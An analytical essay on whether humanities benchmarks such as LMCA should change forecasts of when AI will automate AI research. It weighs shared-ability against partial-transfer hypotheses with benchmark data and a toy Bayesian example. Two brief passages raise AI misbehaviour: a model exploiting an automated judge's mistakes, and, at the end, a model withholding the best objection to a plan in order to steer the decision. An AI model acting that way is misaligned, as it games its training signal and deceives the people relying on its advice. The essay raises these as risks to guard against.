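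The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses measurements of AI research itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. An AI company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their largest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

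They then estimate the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
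| Extending the growth in software speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

AI Futures Project has not used humanities tests in its forecasts. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's original model based that date on METR's coding horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

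No published forecast of general AI progress appears to have used a humanities benchmark as a separate input. The closest is a loose extrapolation from August 2026, in which LMCA's creators, Cooper and colleagues, estimated that the best models would start to saturate LMCA about a year later.

### Why the evidence is mostly technical

Forecasters can only extend trends that somebody has measured, and AI companies mostly advertise technical results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 15 most popular, ten test mathematics, alone or among other subjects, and three test coding. The other two test short factual answers and instruction-following. The most common benchmark, a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8 per cent of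 the releases analysed.

The humanities do appear in the popular tests of general knowledge, though to very different extents:

| Benchmark | Share of questions on the humanities |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | None |
| MMMU | 9%, including social sciences |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9%, including social sciences |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% (law 9, philosophy 4, history 3) |
| MMLU | 23% |

Across the five tests, 18.8 per cent of the questions concern the humanities and social sciences, and 7.3 per cent concern law. This is more than a forecaster might expect, but most humanities scholarship doesn't resemble these questions. Baack and colleagues note that MMLU-Pro's creators describe mathematics and physics as "reasoning-focused" and history and law as "knowledge-heavy". A model can do well on the history questions in such a test by remembering things, which is the part of a historian's work that requires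 the least expertise.

Baack and colleagues studied only public announcements, so developers may run humanities tests that they don't advertise. The announcements still matter, because outside forecasters can't use private scores.

Even coding tests leave out much of the judgement that programmers need. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examined 39 model releases between October 2025 and October 2026 and found 26 public coding benchmarks. Of these, 24 specify what the program should do and grade whether it does it. None is documented as assessing whether the required behaviour is sensible, so a programmer who builds exactly what a confused client requested would pass. The forecasts may therefore miss weak judgement in technical fields as well as in the humanities.

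One published score looks as if it could fill the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Humanities Index* averages four tests:

- GDPval-AA v2, which sets tasks from 44 occupations and ranks the results by blind comparisons;
- 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, in which the model helps simulated customers with telecom problems;
- AA-LCR, which tests reading and reasoning across long documents;
- the humanities and social science part of AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall and how often a model makes up an answer.

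Only the last test is specifically about the humanities, and it covers politics and religion as well as history, literature and philosophy. The third is also relevant, because historians have to read long documents. But a model that gained 40 points on the telecom test and nothing on the others would rise by 10 points on the Humanities Index. Claude Fable 5's score of 53 out of 100 is therefore weak evidence of whether it could interpret a poem or assess a witness. A forecaster who used the index as a separate check on technical benchmarks would partly be counting similar abilities twice.

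### One ability or several

Two main hypotheses describe how technical progress relates to progress in the humanities. Under the shared-ability hypothesis, models differ mainly in one general ability, so whatever makes them better at mathematics also makes them better at judging an argument about Kant. Under the partial-transfer hypothesis, training on verifiable tasks, such as proofs and programs, improves judgement much less than it improves mathematics and coding. If so, technical benchmarks would overstate how fast models are improving at history or philosophy.

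We can't use Epoch's index to decide between them, because giving each model one number assumes that a single ability is worth measuring. Comparing that number with scores on LMCA is more useful. Cooper and colleagues observed in 2025 that their ranking of models largely matched the models' general reputation, with newer and larger versions usually doing better. Across the 31 models they tested that also appear in Epoch AI's table, the correlation between the index and accuracy at ranking objections is about 0.83.

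The 31 models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and GPT-5 would score higher than GPT-3.5 on almost any test. The correlation among the 13 models that score above 140 on the index is a stricter check, and it is still about 0.74. With so few models, though, the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 0.9. The result is good evidence for a large shared ability, at least for the kind of philosophy in LMCA.

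The exceptions fit the other hypothesis. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 12 points higher on Epoch's index than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length. That gap equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Yet the two were about equally good at ranking objections, with losses of 0.104 and 0.103. GPT-5 nano, another small reasoning model, ranked them slightly worse than Claude 3 Opus did, despite leading it by more than 14 points on the index. Reasoning training may have helped these small models much more with checkable problems than with arguments. Small models may also have learned too little philosophy to identify a good point.

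The trend over time is harder to interpret. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines LMCA with tests of consistency and decision theory, has risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues see no sign that it is flattening. They plotted each company's most generally capable model at the time, so the trend doesn't come from selecting models that were good at philosophy. But the index would rise under either hypothesis, only more slowly if transfer is partial, and nobody knows how many points on it should match 14 points on Epoch's index.

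The trend also began at about the time reasoning models appeared, which might suggest that reasoning training caused it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. On the 2025 version of LMCA, where lower is better, their loss barely changed from 0.152 for a January 2024 GPT-4 model to 0.146 for the August 2024 GPT-4o. It then fell to 0.122 for the reasoning model o1, 0.094 for o3 and 0.080 for GPT-5. Anthropic's models don't fit, because their loss fell from 0.148 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.103 for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company had released a reasoning model, and then only to 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Each loss has a margin of error of about 0.02, so only the small changes may be noise.

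### Whether thinking longer helps with arguments

Turning extended reasoning on and off in the same model is a more direct test. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs, each either one model at two settings or two closely related models. The version that reasoned at length did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, compared with a gap of 0.066 between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse with extended reasoning, going from 0.098 to 0.112 (lower is better).

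Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the resulting habits don't carry over well to philosophy. For example, checking each line of a proof doesn't teach a model to notice when an objection is aimed at something the author never said.

This is the best evidence for partial transfer, but it has two limits. It measures only how much extra reasoning helps when a model answers, and the training behind that reasoning could also have improved the model's answers without it. The evidence also dates from 2025, and the scores published in the August 2026 index don't show whether longer reasoning has started to help, because Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort. They could find out fairly cheaply by rerunning the current models at low effort, since LMCA needs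 no new grading.

The ranking of newer models gives weaker evidence. Claude Fable 5 trailed Opus 5 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also trailed other models from their companies on this index, despite leading them on many outside tests. However, Epoch's index puts Fable 5 at 162.5 and Opus 5 at 161.6, with margins of error of about three points each. The two were nearly tied in general ability, so a small difference in philosophy could easily reverse their order.

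The ranking of two models can also change between technical fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Computers can check answers in both fields, so a change in ranking is not enough to show a divide between such work and work that has to be judged.

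METR found something closer to such a divide in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote. AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems where they could easily try many approaches and verify progress. A historian with one chance to interpret a damaged charter has to choose the right reading without the trial and error available to someone who can test a thousand versions of a program.

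More recently, Hong (2026) reported a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, after giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high index score therefore doesn't guarantee good work. The models may have shown poor judgement, but they may also have lacked background that every employee has.

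The evidence suggests that general ability explains most of the difference between models in judging arguments, and that training on checkable tasks carries over only partly to this skill. This may not hold for the rest of the humanities, because LMCA's short arguments are more like mathematics than most literary criticism is. A test of close reading across successive frontier models might show weaker transfer.

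Partial transfer also may not last. The gap may exist only because companies have trained models mainly on tasks that are easy to check. Training on only a few hundred rated objections made Qwen a much better judge. A company that collected tens of thousands of good ratings might change the trend within one generation of models, so a forecast that assumes the humanities will always lag by the same amount could be wrong.

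### A toy example

Suppose a forecaster puts a new model's technical ability at 160 on a scale like Epoch's, where scores rise 14 points a year. A new humanities test then puts the model at 150. All the numbers in this example except the 14 points a year are invented.

How far the forecaster should move towards the new result depends on how uncertain the old estimate was and how noisy the test is:

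share of the gap to move = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the old estimate and N is the variance of the test's errors. If the test's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, N is 36.

If ability is shared, the humanities test is one more noisy measurement of an ability that dozens of technical tests have already measured. The old estimate might have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so V is 2.25 and the forecaster should move 2.25/38.25, or 6 per cent, of the way toward the humanities result. The estimate falls from 160 to 159.4. At 14 points a year, this makes the forecast date about two weeks later.

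If transfer is partial, technical tests are much weaker evidence about ability in the humanities. The forecaster might still have expected a score of about 160, but with a standard deviation of 8 points. V is then 64, and the forecaster should move the estimate 64 per cent of the way towards the observed score, to 153.6. This delays the forecast for humanities work by five or six months, or longer if ability there also grows more slowly. The estimate of the model's mathematical ability hardly changes.

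The result also gives the forecaster some evidence about which hypothesis is true. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, a 10-point gap raises the probability of partial transfer only to 58 per cent, because a noisy test would often produce such a gap even if ability were shared. A 20-point gap raises it to 94 per cent.

Now suppose the forecaster has these conditional estimates for the end of 2027:

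| | If ability is shared | If transfer is partial |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 75% | 70% |
| AI that beats top experts at nearly everything | 60% | 30% |

Averaging them with the new probabilities gives:

| | Before the test | After a 10-point gap | After a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 72.5% | 72% | 70% |
| AI that beats top experts at nearly everything | 45% | 43% | 32% |

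The same bad humanities result barely affects the first forecast but can substantially lower the second. The table understates this because it holds the 30 per cent estimate fixed, and a 20-point deficit in the humanities would probably lower that too.

One test should rarely move a forecast this far. The gap could come from a preference the graders share, such as for one school of criticism, so the forecaster would need a second test with different experts.

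### Automating AI research and beating every expert

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast both a Superhuman AI Researcher and "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

An automated AI researcher could probably do without most humanities skills. It wouldn't have to read Old Uighur or explain a metaphor, and it could settle many disagreements by running an experiment. It would need judgement about which experiment to run, which is why the forecast includes research taste. But a researcher who chooses badly finds out when the experiment fails, while a philosopher may defend a bad argument for a whole career. Poor results on real research tasks, like those Hong reports, should therefore affect this forecast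 more than poor results in literary criticism.

AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would have to do the work of historians, philosophers and legal scholars, unless forecasters take "virtually everything" to exclude those fields. Humanities results may matter even to a forecaster interested in jobs. These fields employ relatively few people, but many others do similar work. Judges weigh conflicting testimony, civil servants compare policies they can't test first, and editors assess the quality of manuscripts. If models are behind in the humanities because the work is hard to check, they may be behind in these jobs too.

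Superhuman AI researchers could plausibly design better training for judgement and soon remove the remaining weaknesses, in which case the order would hardly matter. That is a good reason not to expect a gap of decades. But they would still need to know which judgements were good. Experts' ratings are slow to collect, and a model trained against an automated judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For a while, the supply of reliable expert judgement could limit progress more than the supply of AI researchers does.

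Forecasters could make their assumptions visible by answering two separate questions about the same date: whether AI will be able to do a leading laboratory's research, and whether specialists will prefer AI's history articles to those of top historians when they don't know who wrote them. If forecasters give almost the same probability for both, they are assuming either that research skill carries over almost completely to history or that any gap will be closed very quickly.

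### Advice on the risks of AI

Humanities results may help show what else AI can do by the time it automates research, even if they don't change the forecast date. Cooper and colleagues, who built their tests with research on AI risk in mind, argue that once models do this work as well as human experts, AI's contribution could soon far exceed what people produce unaided. A major question is therefore how early models become good at this work relative to when they become dangerous.

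Much of this work resembles philosophy more than programming. Suppose a government is considering an agreement under which every leading company stops training larger models for a year. It can't compare the same year with and without the agreement, so its advisers have to judge whether the agreement would hold, whether an objection to it is central or minor, and whether two of their own assumptions contradict each other. LMCA tests the second of these skills fairly directly, and the consistency test in the index covers something like the third.

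The order in which these abilities arrive could matter a great deal. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to make it share human goals. They want the industry to pause or substantially slow down before then. Under the shared-ability hypothesis, the models that make the question of pausing urgent would also give good advice on it. Under partial transfer, companies could have AI that speeds up AI research before they have any that can reliably tell a strong argument for pausing from a weak one.

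The existing forecasts are too rough to show whether LMCA will start to saturate before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that saturation will start around August 2027, and extending the recent trend in research taste gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September. An error of a few months in either forecast could reverse the order. Saturating LMCA would also be only a first step, because an adviser has to think of objections nobody has raised, and the index doesn't yet test that.

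Good judgement alone wouldn't make a model's advice trustworthy. A model could identify the best objection to a plan and leave it out to help the plan go ahead. Cooper and colleagues' tests measure whether a model can tell good arguments from bad ones, so anyone relying on its advice would need other evidence of its honesty.
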